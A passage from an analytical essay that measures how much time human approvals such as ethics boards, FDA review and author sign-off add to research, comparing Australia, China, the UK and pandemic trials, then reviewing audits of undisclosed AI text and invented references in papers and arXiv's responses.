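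The breakdown below uses an osteoporosis drug to show how the steps add up. It combines measured times with assumptions, and it assumes that no steps overlap, except that the FDA's first 30 days overlap with the first ethics review.

| Step | Months | Where the figure comes from | Human sign-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review before each of three phases, with the FDA's 30 days | 4 | AAHRPP's 42-day median, three times | Yes |
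| Phase 1 and phase 2 trials | 24 | Within the FDA's typical ranges | No |
| Phase 3 contracts and site start-up | 6 | Assumption | Mostly no |
| Phase 3 recruitment | 12 | Assumption | No |
| Phase 3 required observation time | 48 | Middle of three to five years | No |
| Analysis and preparing the application | 6 | Assumption | No |
| Final FDA review | 12 | The agency's target for a standard review of a new drug | Yes |
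| Total | 112 | | 16 months, or 14 percent |

Human sign-off itself takes about a seventh of the nine years. Three-quarters of that is the FDA's final review, in which agency staff examine the trial data. The approvals needed to start the trials take about 4 percent of the nine years.

The site start-up time is the least certain number in the table. If start-up took 784 days, as it did at the stroke sites, the total would grow by about 20 months. Sign-off would make up 12 percent of that total if none of the extra time went to approvals, and 27 percent if all of it did.

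The medical centre's records provide a rough check on the 4 percent figure. Full-board reviews there took 60 days on average, and studies that went on to enrol participants stayed open for a mean of 43 months after approval, so approval took between 4 and 5 percent of the combined time. Another 144 approved studies failed to enrol participants and stayed open for almost 21 months on average. Board members spent scarce hours reviewing each of these, so an AI system that predicted which studies would fail to enrol participants could save their time as well as researchers'.

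### What could shorten an osteoporosis trial

The long wait for fractures to occur makes these osteoporosis trials expensive as well as slow. Asimov Press puts the cost of one trial, which enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, at $500 million to $1 billion. The cost of ethics review is negligible by comparison. Asimov Press also says that only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

AI could remove some of the other steps. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the company Formation Bio's claim that it can save up to 50 percent of a trial's time by speeding up recruitment, regulatory filings and other administration, without changing the treatment period. A 50 percent saving may be possible for a drug that shows its effect in weeks. In the osteoporosis example, however, observation takes about two-thirds of the time from the phase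 3 ethics review to the finished application, so removing everything else would save only about a third.

Changing which evidence regulators accept could save more time than speeding up approvals. Bone density changes long before enough fractures have occurred to count, so a trial that measured density might need two years of observation instead of four. That would save 24 months, compared with 16 from abolishing every approval in the table. Asimov Press describes a 12-year effort to have the FDA accept bone density as a substitute for fractures in trials. Sponsors held the trial data separately, nobody had much incentive to pay for work that would benefit competitors, and the regulatory process was long and opaque. This was also a wait for human approval, and probably the one that delayed the field most, but boards' turnaround statistics omit it because they cover approvals of studies, not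 of measurements.

### When approval is most of the project

In short, low-risk studies, by contrast, approval can take up most of the project. Suppose an AI system can design a harmless online experiment, recruit volunteers and analyse their answers in two days. AAHRPP's median for an exemption decision is 10 days, so the project would take 12 days, with approval accounting for 83 percent of it. If the study needed expedited review, the 18-day median would raise that share to 90 percent. Without AI, the same experiment might have taken three months, and a 10-day approval would have been about a tenth of that.

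The 10 days are largely the institution's choice, because the rules would let it hand many exemption decisions to software, which could make them much faster. A laboratory running exempt experiments one after another would gain far more from same-day decisions than a drug company would from a faster ethics board.

### Journals and preprints

Peer review usually takes longer than ethics review, and its length varies by field. The broadest comparison, Björk and Solomon's *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (2013), sampled 2,700 papers from 135 journals. The average time from submission to publication was 9 months in chemistry and 18 months in business and economics. Both figures overstate review time because they include the wait between acceptance and publication. A field's average is also a poor guide to any single paper, because most of the variation in time to acceptance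 was between papers in the same journal.

Peer review delays the certification of results, but it seldom stops the next piece of research. Researchers can post a preprint, a version that others can read before peer review, usually within days of finishing it. Another laboratory or an AI system can then build on the result during the review. The wait for certification still matters for jobs and grants, and for doctors who are reluctant to change treatment based on an unreviewed paper. Scientists in fields where preprints are rare still face most of the old delay, more because of habit than because of any rule.

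### How delay affects investment

Delays can also stop projects from starting. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found, according to Asimov Press, that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumours. For blood cancers, the FDA usually accepts early measurements in place of survival, so trials are shorter and treatments can reach the market much sooner. The researchers attribute the gap in investment to the patent life that longer trials use up.

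Their estimate, mentioned above, that investment rises 7 to 23 percent for each year saved gives a rough idea of how much approval times reduce investment. If the effect is proportional, saving six weeks of ethics review would raise investment by about 1 to 3 percent, and cutting the final FDA review from a year to six months would raise it by about 4 to 12 percent. Both ranges are extrapolated from cancer trials that differed in length mostly because of how long patients were observed. A shorter review might affect investors differently, for instance if they thought it made a later safety scandal more likely. University researchers with public grants depend much less on patents, so the estimate is a poor guide to how they would respond.

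### Lives lost to ethics review

In 2011, Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider tried to estimate how many patients die while ethics rules delay a useful treatment. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial of clot treatments for heart attacks that published its results in 1988. In Hunter's account of their calculation, about 19,600 patients a month could have benefited, treatment would have saved 5.6 percent of them, 75 percent would have received it, and the delay was eight months. Multiplying these figures, with some rounding, gives 6,538 deaths.

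The eight months came from the trial enrolling patients more slowly in the United States than in Britain, which Whitney and Schneider attributed to American rules requiring fully informed consent. Hunter objects that researchers ought to ask for consent whether or not a regulator requires it, so most of the deaths cannot be blamed on regulation. People can disagree about how much to explain to someone having a heart attack, but he is right that a faster board would not have saved these months.

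He also points out that ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial. Most trials save few lives or none, so delaying them does little harm. IFP presents the ISIS-2 figure as an example of a lower-bound estimate, but that is hard to defend because the trial was chosen for how well its treatment worked. An estimate for the whole system would need the average benefit of all delayed trials, including the failures.

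It would also need the number of people boards protect. Astral Codex Ten, reviewing a later book by Whitney, says that the stricter American system since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. There is little evidence to check the estimate of deaths prevented. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the two agencies responsible for ethics boards had not assessed how well board reviews protect participants. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that more studies of review times and consistency will not help unless they also collect data on participants' welfare and rights.

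Hunter's remaining objection is that researchers work on other projects while a board reads their application, so the total amount of research hardly changes. This is largely right when researchers' time is the scarce resource. Only the work already put into the waiting study goes unused during the wait. If that is a tenth of the project, a 77-day wait sets back a busy researcher's finished output by about eight days.

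The objection weakens as AI makes research labour abundant. A laboratory with enough AI labour to start every promising project at once has no other useful work to do during the 77 days, so each result arrives the full 77 days late. A company with a single drug already faces the same delay because it has no other project to work on.

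## Comparisons of places and periods with lighter approval

The time an approval takes is a poor guide to how much time a country would save by dropping it. Abolishing a six-week review might save no time if a company was waiting for a hospital contract anyway, or many months if the company had been gathering evidence mainly to satisfy the reviewer. Comparing places and periods with lighter approval is a more direct test, but an imperfect one, because governments that lighten approvals usually change other things at the same time.

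### Australia's notification scheme

In Australia, a company that wants to start a trial normally needs an ethics committee's approval but only has to notify the national regulator. Linear Clinical Research, a company that runs trials there, says about 98 percent of Australian trials use this Clinical Trial Notification scheme, including first tests in people. The regulator acknowledges the notification within days and reviews no data. The ethics committee assesses the science and the drug's safety as well as the ethics, work that the United States divides between the FDA and an ethics board. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial, and some high-risk biological products need its approval in advance, according to Altasciences' *IND and CTA Submission Principles and Timelines* (2026).

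In her essay for Asimov Press, Teslo says Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American ones, a figure she takes from informal interviews with industry leaders. IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) also relies largely on interviews, but it breaks the time down. It estimates that going from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose takes about 26.5 months in the United States and 19 in Australia. That is 28 percent less time, rather than the 50 percent Teslo's figure implies, although her interviewees may have been describing a shorter part of the process.

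The FDA's 30-day review can account for only about one of those 7.5 months. Most of the gap comes from work that companies do before they file, especially on manufacturing. Sponsors told IFP that FDA reviewers typically expect several months of data on the drug's stability in storage, while Australia accepts shorter tests that cover the dosing period. American companies also tend to validate their laboratory tests fully before filing. The FDA doesn't formally require this, and it can take six months to a year for one new test of a biological drug's potency. IFP estimates that lighter manufacturing demands save six to nine months, and a summit brief from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2026) also names these demands as a key cause of slow American starts. An AI system could write up the storage data in minutes, but collecting the data would still take months.

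Companies might do less of this work if the FDA stopped reviewing their plans, because no reviewer could then order a clinical hold before the trial. Fear of a hold leads companies to routinely submit too much, according to Karim Mikhail, acting director of the FDA's centre for biological products, in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*. But Australia also exempts phase 1 trials from the manufacturing standard that American law applies to all drugs. Some of the caution is also just habit. IFP cites a Reagan-Udall Foundation report of companies running long, unnecessary toxicology studies in two species because an earlier application for a similar compound had included them. The FDA could probably recover much of the lost time by making clear that it doesn't want such studies, while still reading every application.

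IFP attributes roughly six more months of the American timeline to ethics review and hospital contracts. It says boards typically wait for the FDA to finish, although the rules let both reviews run at once. Accredited American organisations take a median of 42 days to complete a full-board review, so contracts probably account for more of the six months than boards do. Australia makes every site use a common contract, which saves time without removing any approval of the research.

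Measured times also suggest an advantage smaller than twofold. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials* covers 150 site openings, 126 of them in Australia. The median wait for ethics approval was 48 days at the Australian sites and 42 days at the American ones. Phase 1 trials took 15 days, but there were only 17 of them, and the difference between phases was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors. In *Assessing site performance in the Altair study, a multinational clinical trial*, sites opened a median of 177 days after the protocol's release in Australia and 265 days in Europe, so Australia took a third less time.

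For a single drug, 7.5 months is a small part of the roughly ten years that development takes. It matters more to a company that redesigns its drug after each first test in people. If each test took six months, such a company could complete 3.7 rounds in ten years in the United States and 4.8 in Australia. In Australia, the AI systems that design drugs would get about 30 percent more rounds of the human data that Teslo says they need.

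Australia ran 18.5 trials per million people in 2022 and the United States 8.5, according to IFP. Lighter approval can't explain the whole difference, because trials also cost about 28 percent less in Australia and young companies can claim back 43.5 percent of their spending. Not all of these trials add to the world's research, either. North American biotech companies sponsor 42 percent of Australia's phase 1 cancer trials, and many of those would presumably have taken place in North America at a later date.

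IFP says that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference in safety. This gives some reassurance about common harms but very little about rare disasters. If a disaster happened once in 10,000 trials, there would be about two on average in that period, but there could easily be none or four by chance, so Australia's record couldn't show whether dropping the regulator's review had doubled the risk.

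### China's deadline

Before 2015, Chinese drug regulation suffered from strict trial requirements, too few trained reviewers and a large backlog, according to *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*. In July 2018 the regulator adopted a rule much like the FDA's. Under this rule, a trial may go ahead if the agency raises no objection within 60 working days of the company paying its fee, according to *The China tuberculosis clinical trials consortium network*.

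China's limit of sixty working days is about twelve weeks, nearly three times the FDA's limit. Yet Mikhail says that phase 1 trials that may take up to two years in the United States finish in nine months in China. He was arguing for reform and compared an American maximum with what seems to be a typical Chinese time, so the true gap is probably smaller. The regulators' deadlines can't explain the gap, because the American deadline is shorter.

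The deadline may have done more to make China faster than it was in the past. *Advanced therapy medicinal products in China* says the new system cut the time limit for reviewing trial applications from 90 days to 60. But a limit has little effect if the agency can't meet it, and by then the agency had spent three years working through its backlog. *Review time of oncology drugs and its underlying factors* cites a report that the agency decided more than 90 percent of applications on time in 2018. The agency also began encouraging companies to meet its reviewers before filing, which added human review at an earlier stage, and rejections of cell and gene therapy trials fell markedly.

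It is hard to tell how many decisions the default removed. The company may start if the reviewer lets the deadline pass, whether the reviewer studied the application and found nothing wrong or never opened it.

Many Chinese trials then wait longer for their first participant than they did for the regulator. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* reports that 56.3 percent of new drug trials began recruiting within six months in 2023, up from 51.4 percent in 2021. The rest took more than six months, at least twice the regulator's limit. China has since opened a 30-working-day route for some innovative drugs, which saves up to six more weeks, a small part of the wait for the slower trials.

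China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021, and by 2024 China was registering 39 percent of all trials, according to HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer*. *Operation TrialBlazer* attributes this growth to government backing and sustained investment as well as streamlined rules. Over the same years, China also began to accept data from foreign trials and adopted international standards. These figures do not show whether participants were as safe as before.

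### Combined review in the United Kingdom

A company planning a drug trial in the UK now sends one application to both the medicines regulator and an ethics committee. Both still review it. Combining the applications removes duplicate paperwork and lets the two reviews run at the same time, but it doesn't remove a human decision.

The clearest British figures come from a fast-track ethics review that later became part of the combined system. The Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics committees in England, piloted it from January 2021 for phase 1 and global trials unrelated to COVID-19. Between January and October 2021, fast-track committees took a median of 14 days, compared with 28 for ordinary full committees. The two groups reviewed different kinds of trials, and sponsors of global trials may submit better applications, so the committees' speed may explain only part of the difference.

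Two weeks is also a small saving on a long project. Saving 14 days before each of three phases would shorten the osteoporosis drug programme in the earlier breakdown, which took more than nine years, by just over 1 percent. Trials also seem to have stayed slow to start despite faster ethics review. In a statement signed in November 2024, Peter Horby, who co-led Britain's largest COVID-19 treatment trial, recommended that the country find out why its trials were slow to begin.

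### The pandemic

Horby's own trial, RECOVERY, which tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, had started quickly. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (2025), he says that he and his colleagues met on 4 March 2020 to discuss the design and had a first draft of the protocol by 6 March. England's chief medical officer backed the plan on 10 March. The team applied for ethics and regulatory approval on 13 March, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, and enrolled the first patient on 19 March.

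The ethics committee and the regulator both had to approve RECOVERY within those six days. The Health Research Authority required researchers to get ethics review before starting a COVID-19 study, according to a notice reproduced in the University of Westminster's *Update from the Health Research Authority* (2020). Training requirements did become lighter. Staff needed instruction in good clinical practice only if they took on work outside their usual responsibilities, according to *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents*. The regulator audited RECOVERY in March 2021, and Horby complains that the inspectors applied the guidance too rigidly.

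Approvals came quickly because reviewers put COVID-19 studies first. The Health Research Authority's *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2020) describes more than 300 applications. Committees reviewed the most urgent tenth in under 24 hours, another 60 percent in under 72 hours and the rest within a week. Full approval took seven days on average. The authority called this a 90 percent reduction, which implies a normal time of about 70 days. Its later median for ordinary ethics review was 28 days, so the size of the saving depends on which steps and studies one counts.

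Reviewers handled about 700 COVID-19 studies over a year, half of them within 36 hours, according to the BMJ's *Fast track research approval "here to stay," says regulator*. This speed relied on unpaid committee members joining extra meetings at very short notice and on a 30 percent fall in other applications, neither of which was likely to last. Giving some applications priority also works only while most don't have it. The Health Research Authority later restricted the fast track to studies that met a limited set of criteria, partly because there were so many studies, according to its *COVID-19 research*.

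The RECOVERY trial enrolled 10,000 patients in two months. If it had started two months later, it would have missed most of the first wave. Within 100 days, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. In March 2021, NHS England estimated that the drug had already saved 22,000 lives in the UK.

Most trials couldn't match that pace even with instant approval. *Additional consensus recommendations* lists four advantages of the COVID-19 trials: a sudden abundance of patients, research staff moved from other work, mostly familiar drugs, and outcomes that doctors could measure after 28 days.

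REMAP-CAP, an international trial of intensive care treatments that also recruited in Britain, had most of its approvals, an adaptable protocol, funding and staff before the pandemic began. According to evidence given to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025), its team amended the protocol on 31 January 2020 and recruited its first COVID-19 patient on 9 March, ten days before RECOVERY did. People had still approved the research, but they had done much of the work in advance. A laboratory that expects AI to propose many similar studies could save time in the same way.

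RECOVERY's later test of the antiviral molnupiravir shows that fast approval can achieve little when a trial has no supply of the drug. Horby's team first asked to test it on 12 October 2021. An advisory panel formally recommended it on 13 December, and the team had ethics and regulatory approval a week later. But the government didn't agree to supply the drug until 18 January, and enrolment began on 24 January, 104 days after the first request. The comparison ended with 923 patients, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

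Lighter rules on treatment helped research less than fast approval of trials did. According to Horby, American doctors gave plasma from recovered patients to more than 100,000 people outside randomised trials. The RECOVERY trial then randomised 11,558 patients and found no benefit from the plasma. Horby says that using unproven treatments outside trials wastes resources and makes reliable evidence harder to get.

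Many of the trials that did start were of little use, so the number approved overstates how productive research was during the pandemic. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* (Hanney, Straus and Holmes, 2022) describes studies that were too small, badly designed or duplicated elsewhere. It quotes the FDA's conclusion that the "vast majority" of trials of COVID-19 treatments weren't designed to produce actionable information.

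### One board for many hospitals

The United States has removed some approvals. Since 2020, the Common Rule has generally required American institutions in the same federally funded study to rely on one ethics board. As IFP notes, the FDA's rules permit this for drug trials but don't require it.

Few studies directly compare approval times before and after the American rule. In the INVESTED vaccine trial, central review took 40 days less than local review on average. European studies are less favorable to central review. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* timed approvals for an observational study of brain injury and found a median of 138 days for central review and 50 for local review.

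Part of the reason is that central approval often came on top of local approval. The median was 98 days where one national approval covered every hospital, and 189 days where hospitals also needed an extensive local review. Countries differed in other ways too. The fastest approvals took one day, in Serbia and Romania, and the slowest took 535 days, at a British centre. An approval given in one day may have involved very little examination. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* found medians of one month in countries with centralised approval and two months in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

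Even if a single board takes just as long to approve a study, it uses far fewer reviewer hours. If 20 hospitals each spend ten hours on the same protocol, they use 200 hours. One board could review it in ten, plus whatever time the hospitals spend on local matters. The rule therefore raises the number of studies that can be reviewed, which may turn out to be the rule's main benefit if AI greatly increases the number of multi-site studies.

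Fewer reviews could also make participants safer. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* cites Jerry Menikoff, then head of the federal office that oversees the Common Rule. He argued in 2010 that having many boards review one study spreads responsibility so thinly that participants may face undue risks. That is plausible, since each board can assume that another has checked the difficult parts. But if there is only one board, any problem it misses will reach every hospital.

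### Exemptions and the Michigan checklist

The revised Common Rule also widened the exemptions from board review in January 2019, adding harmless behavioural experiments and more uses of existing records. The AAHRPP medians were 10 days for exemption decisions and 18 for expedited reviews, so a study that moved from expedited review to exemption might save roughly eight days. The saving could be smaller, because exempt studies are simpler and might have passed quickly anyway. It could also be larger if institutions stopped checking exemptions by hand.

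An earlier dispute shows that a project's classification can affect whether it continues. Michigan hospitals working with Johns Hopkins University had adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters in intensive care, and bloodstream infections fell by about two-thirds. The university's board had treated the project as exempt, but in 2007 the federal office decided it was research that needed board review, and the hospitals stopped collecting data. Early the next year, the office let the work continue.

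The halt delayed a low-risk project for months, though no one had complained that the checklist had harmed anyone. But hospitals could keep using the checklist, so the halt may not have caused the infections that a ban would have. Ordinary review might have delayed the project only a little if it had come at the start. In the quality-improvement study that Patel and colleagues followed through 14 review boards, hospitals took an average of 89 days to start work after receiving the study documents, and approval took 14 of those days. Exempting the study from review would have saved at most about a sixth of that time, unless it also led the hospitals to apply sooner.

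### Fewer decisions or faster ones

These cases saved time in different ways, and removing a human decision was seldom the main one.

| Change | Approximate saving | Human decision removed | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian notification, compared with the US | 7.5 months | The regulator's review before the trial | Less manufacturing evidence |
| China's 2018 deadline | 30 days off the official limit | Only where the agency stays silent without reviewing | Probably the cleared backlog and earlier advice |
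| UK fast-track ethics review | 14 days | None | The same review, done sooner |
| RECOVERY's approvals | Weeks | None | Priority over other studies |
| Single board in INVESTED | 40 days | Separate local reviews | Fewer reviews |
| Wider US exemptions | Perhaps 8 days | The board's approval | A simpler check |

In Australia, removing the regulator's 30-day review directly explains at most about an eighth of the saving. Earlier reviews and standard contracts explain some of the rest, and the largest part comes from asking for less evidence. For RECOVERY, essentially all the time saved on approvals came from making the same decisions sooner. Only the single-board rule and the exemptions saved time mainly by having fewer people decide, and their measured savings are a few weeks at most.

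Removing a reviewer may have a larger effect than the direct share suggests, if companies gather so much evidence only because someone at the FDA will read it. A new American pilot should help to settle this. The FDA will still decide on every application, but outside research institutions will help companies prepare, and the agency will read each part as the companies finish it. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) describes the aim as rethinking what happens before the 30-day clock starts. The first applications should arrive in 2027, according to *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (BioCentury, 2026). If companies in the pilot start trials about as soon as they would in Australia, the FDA's decision was not the obstacle. If they keep over-preparing, or the outside institutions become another layer of review, as IFP fears, the case for removing the decision will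 be stronger.

Faster decisions also become harder to sustain as the number of studies grows. British committees reviewed urgent studies within a day by working extra hours while receiving fewer applications of other kinds. They could not have done this if AI had tripled applications of every kind, unless it had also shortened each review. Exemptions, single boards and approvals that cover many studies at once avoid this problem because they reduce the number of reviews. They have saved less time than faster review so far, but they would probably matter more if AI made studies much easier to propose.

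## Audits and cases of AI-made work under human names or none

Ethics boards can save time by reviewing fewer studies or reviewing them sooner. Authors can save time more easily, because they approve their own papers and decide how carefully to check them. Several groups have audited what authors do under the new rules on AI, and arXiv has repeatedly tightened its own rules to deal with authors who don't check.

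### Disclosing AI use

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. About 70 percent had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these (3,556) allowed AI if authors disclosed it, while 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure.

He and Bu then estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their method estimates the share of AI text in a large group of papers but can't identify which papers contain it. The share rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Three other detection methods showed the same trend.

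This is weak evidence that the policies failed, because almost none of them tried to reduce AI use. There is no reason to expect less AI text in a journal that permits AI and asks authors to disclose it than in one with no policy. The sample included only 27 bans, too few to show whether bans work. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers in the policy group probably came out before the policy existed.

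Disclosure is a fairer test, since the policies called for it. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, about one in a thousand. The rate had risen to only 0.43 percent by early 2025, when their estimate of AI use was roughly 17 percent. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI policies. Since such journals made up 70 percent of the sample, the policies seem to have made little difference to whether authors disclosed, although 76 papers are too few to be confident.

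The true disclosure rate may be somewhat higher, because He and Bu counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections. Many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references, and a few ask for it in the cover letter or submission system.

Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a commercial AI-text detector over submissions to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research, where they work. The detector flagged 23 percent of the abstracts submitted in 2024 and 10 percent of the methods sections. The journals required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than a quarter did, according to a *Nature* report that Price (2025) excerpts in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

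The 13 journals of the JAMA Network ask authors at submission whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers for 82,829 manuscripts. Authors declared AI use in 1.6 percent of manuscripts in September 2023 and 4.2 percent in May 2025. The later figure is about ten times the rate that He and Bu found in published papers a few months earlier, so a direct question probably prompts more disclosure than a policy on a website. But 4.2 percent is still far below the 23 percent of abstracts that the detector flagged at the cancer journals.

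### How far to trust the detectors

These comparisons depend on AI-text detectors, which have a poor reputation. Evanko and Di Natale tested theirs on 18,467 manuscripts from before ChatGPT's release, almost none of which could have contained chatbot text. It flagged 40 abstracts, or 0.22 percent, so false alarms can't explain a figure of 23 percent. The test does not measure how much AI text the detector misses.

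More seriously, neither study could distinguish a paper that AI wrote from one that it translated or polished. A Japanese chemist who does all the research herself and asks a chatbot to correct her English may have checked every word. At the cancer journals, authors in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI, and half of the authors who declared AI use to the JAMA Network said they used it for language and editing. The figures therefore show that many authors failed to disclose AI use, but not how many failed to check its output.

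He and Bu suggest that authors don't disclose AI use because they worry that editors and reviewers will think less of the work. This worry may be justified. Editors at the cancer journals rejected manuscripts with AI text before peer review substantially more often than others, though weaker papers may contain more AI text. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, is less sympathetic. Quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, he compares nondisclosure to hiding a conflict of interest and calls it a lie.

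The cancer journals also tested a ban on AI use, though only for reviewers. After the ban, the number of reviews containing AI text fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023. (This is a drop of about a quarter, although Evanko and Di Natale call it more than half.) The number then started rising again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviews. AI use doesn't seem to have made reviewing faster, at least among the few reviewers who declared it. At the JAMA Network, they took 12.6 days on average and the others took 11.8.

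### References to papers that don't exist

An invented reference is better evidence that nobody checked. Language models sometimes produce a plausible title, journal and list of authors for a paper that doesn't exist. An author who tried to open the paper would usually discover this within a minute.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for invented references and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. The papers came from PubMed Central's open-access collection and dated from January 2023 to February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the search found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing an invented reference rose from one in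 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Topaz's group probably missed many fake references. They could verify only the 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references that had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, and an invented paper is less likely to have either. They used AI to separate fakes from formatting mistakes, and estimated what share of the references they flagged were really fake but not how many fakes they overlooked, as Practical Neurology notes. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

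In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched large citation databases for the titles of 111 million references from arXiv, PubMed Central, bioRxiv (biology preprints) and SSRN (preprints mainly in social science and law). Some genuine references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers attributed any later rise above that level to references invented by AI, without having to judge individual references.

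By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

The two audits produced very different rates of invented references. The Lancet total works out at about one in 24,000, while Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central is about one in 370. Timing explains some of the gap, since the Lancet figure averages over three years and Zhao and colleagues' figure comes from a month near the peak. The references that the Lancet audit left out may explain much of the rest. Zhao and colleagues' method could also overcount if authors began to cite obscure but genuine sources more often, although the team searched Google Scholar for these. The true rate for biomedicine is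 probably between the two. Both groups found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

Other people's checks caught few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. Specialists in language models missed some too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

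### What an invented reference proves

Thomas Dietterich of arXiv thinks readers can't trust anything in a paper that shows a clear sign of unchecked AI output. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA Network journals, argue in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, because its authors accepted responsibility for all of it.

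This seems too strong for most of these papers. An author might spend months on an analysis and then let a chatbot fill out the introduction. In the Lancet audit, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and Topaz would correct such papers unless the references were central to their conclusions. He thinks differently about a paper in which 18 of 30 references appear to be fake. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the NIH, also says the answer depends on what the reference was meant to support.

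A single invented reference proves that no author checked it, even though every author had accepted responsibility for the paper. Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates of invented references in papers by larger teams. This may be because a larger team is more likely to include someone who reads the bibliography, though large teams also tend to be more experienced.

When Topaz's group finished the audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of the affected papers. Some publishers may not have known about the invented references until the audit. PLOS, a large open-access publisher, told Retraction Watch that it doesn't automatically treat an invented reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

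Software can easily check whether a cited paper exists, and Topaz and his colleagues want journals to do this before peer review begins. This would keep fake papers out of reference lists, but authors could run the same software and delete whatever failed, without reading the other papers they cite. Auditors would then lose their best evidence that authors hadn't read the papers they cited. The harder problem, which Zhao and colleagues expect to remain, is real papers cited for claims they don't contain. An author can find this out only by reading the paper.

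### What a nominal signature costs

An author's sign-off limits output only to the extent that the author checks the work. The scientist in the earlier example could properly vouch for 30 papers a year at 50 hours each, but at five minutes each she could sign 18,000. The rule that every paper needs a human author allows both, so on its own it barely limits what AI can add.

Some evidence suggests that output has grown fastest among people who check their work least. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose arXiv papers contained invented references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than researchers who wrote comparable papers. By 2025 this gap had largely closed. Relative to the comparison group, their output had roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN. They were often early in their careers and would probably have caught up somewhat anyway, but AI has plausibly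 helped them write faster.

A signature also used to be reasonable evidence that someone had gone through a paper's argument. Apart from cases of ghostwriting and inattentive co-authors, writing a paper meant reading it, so journals could rely on the signature without testing it. Authors can now use AI to produce a paper without reading it, but the form they sign has stayed much the same. Editors and readers who want to know whether anyone checked the paper have to find out for themselves, which shifts to them some of the time the author saved.

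### arXiv's ban and its cap

Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees look over each arXiv submission before it appears, though they don't review it as a journal would. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, Gault (2026) reported for the technology news site 404 Media. If moderators' total hours had stayed the same over the last two years, each submission would now get about half as much of their time.

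arXiv responded with a series of rules:

| Date | Rule | What arXiv has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | No more review articles or position papers in computer science | The type of paper |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one | Nothing about the paper |
| May 2026 | A one-year ban for unchecked AI output | Whether the evidence is beyond dispute |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month per author, with at most three active at once | Nothing about the paper |

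The ban is the only one of these rules aimed directly at authors who don't check. It requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as an invented reference or a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich said that once the ban ended, authors would have to get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that arXiv will demand this only in some cases, and typically for three papers.

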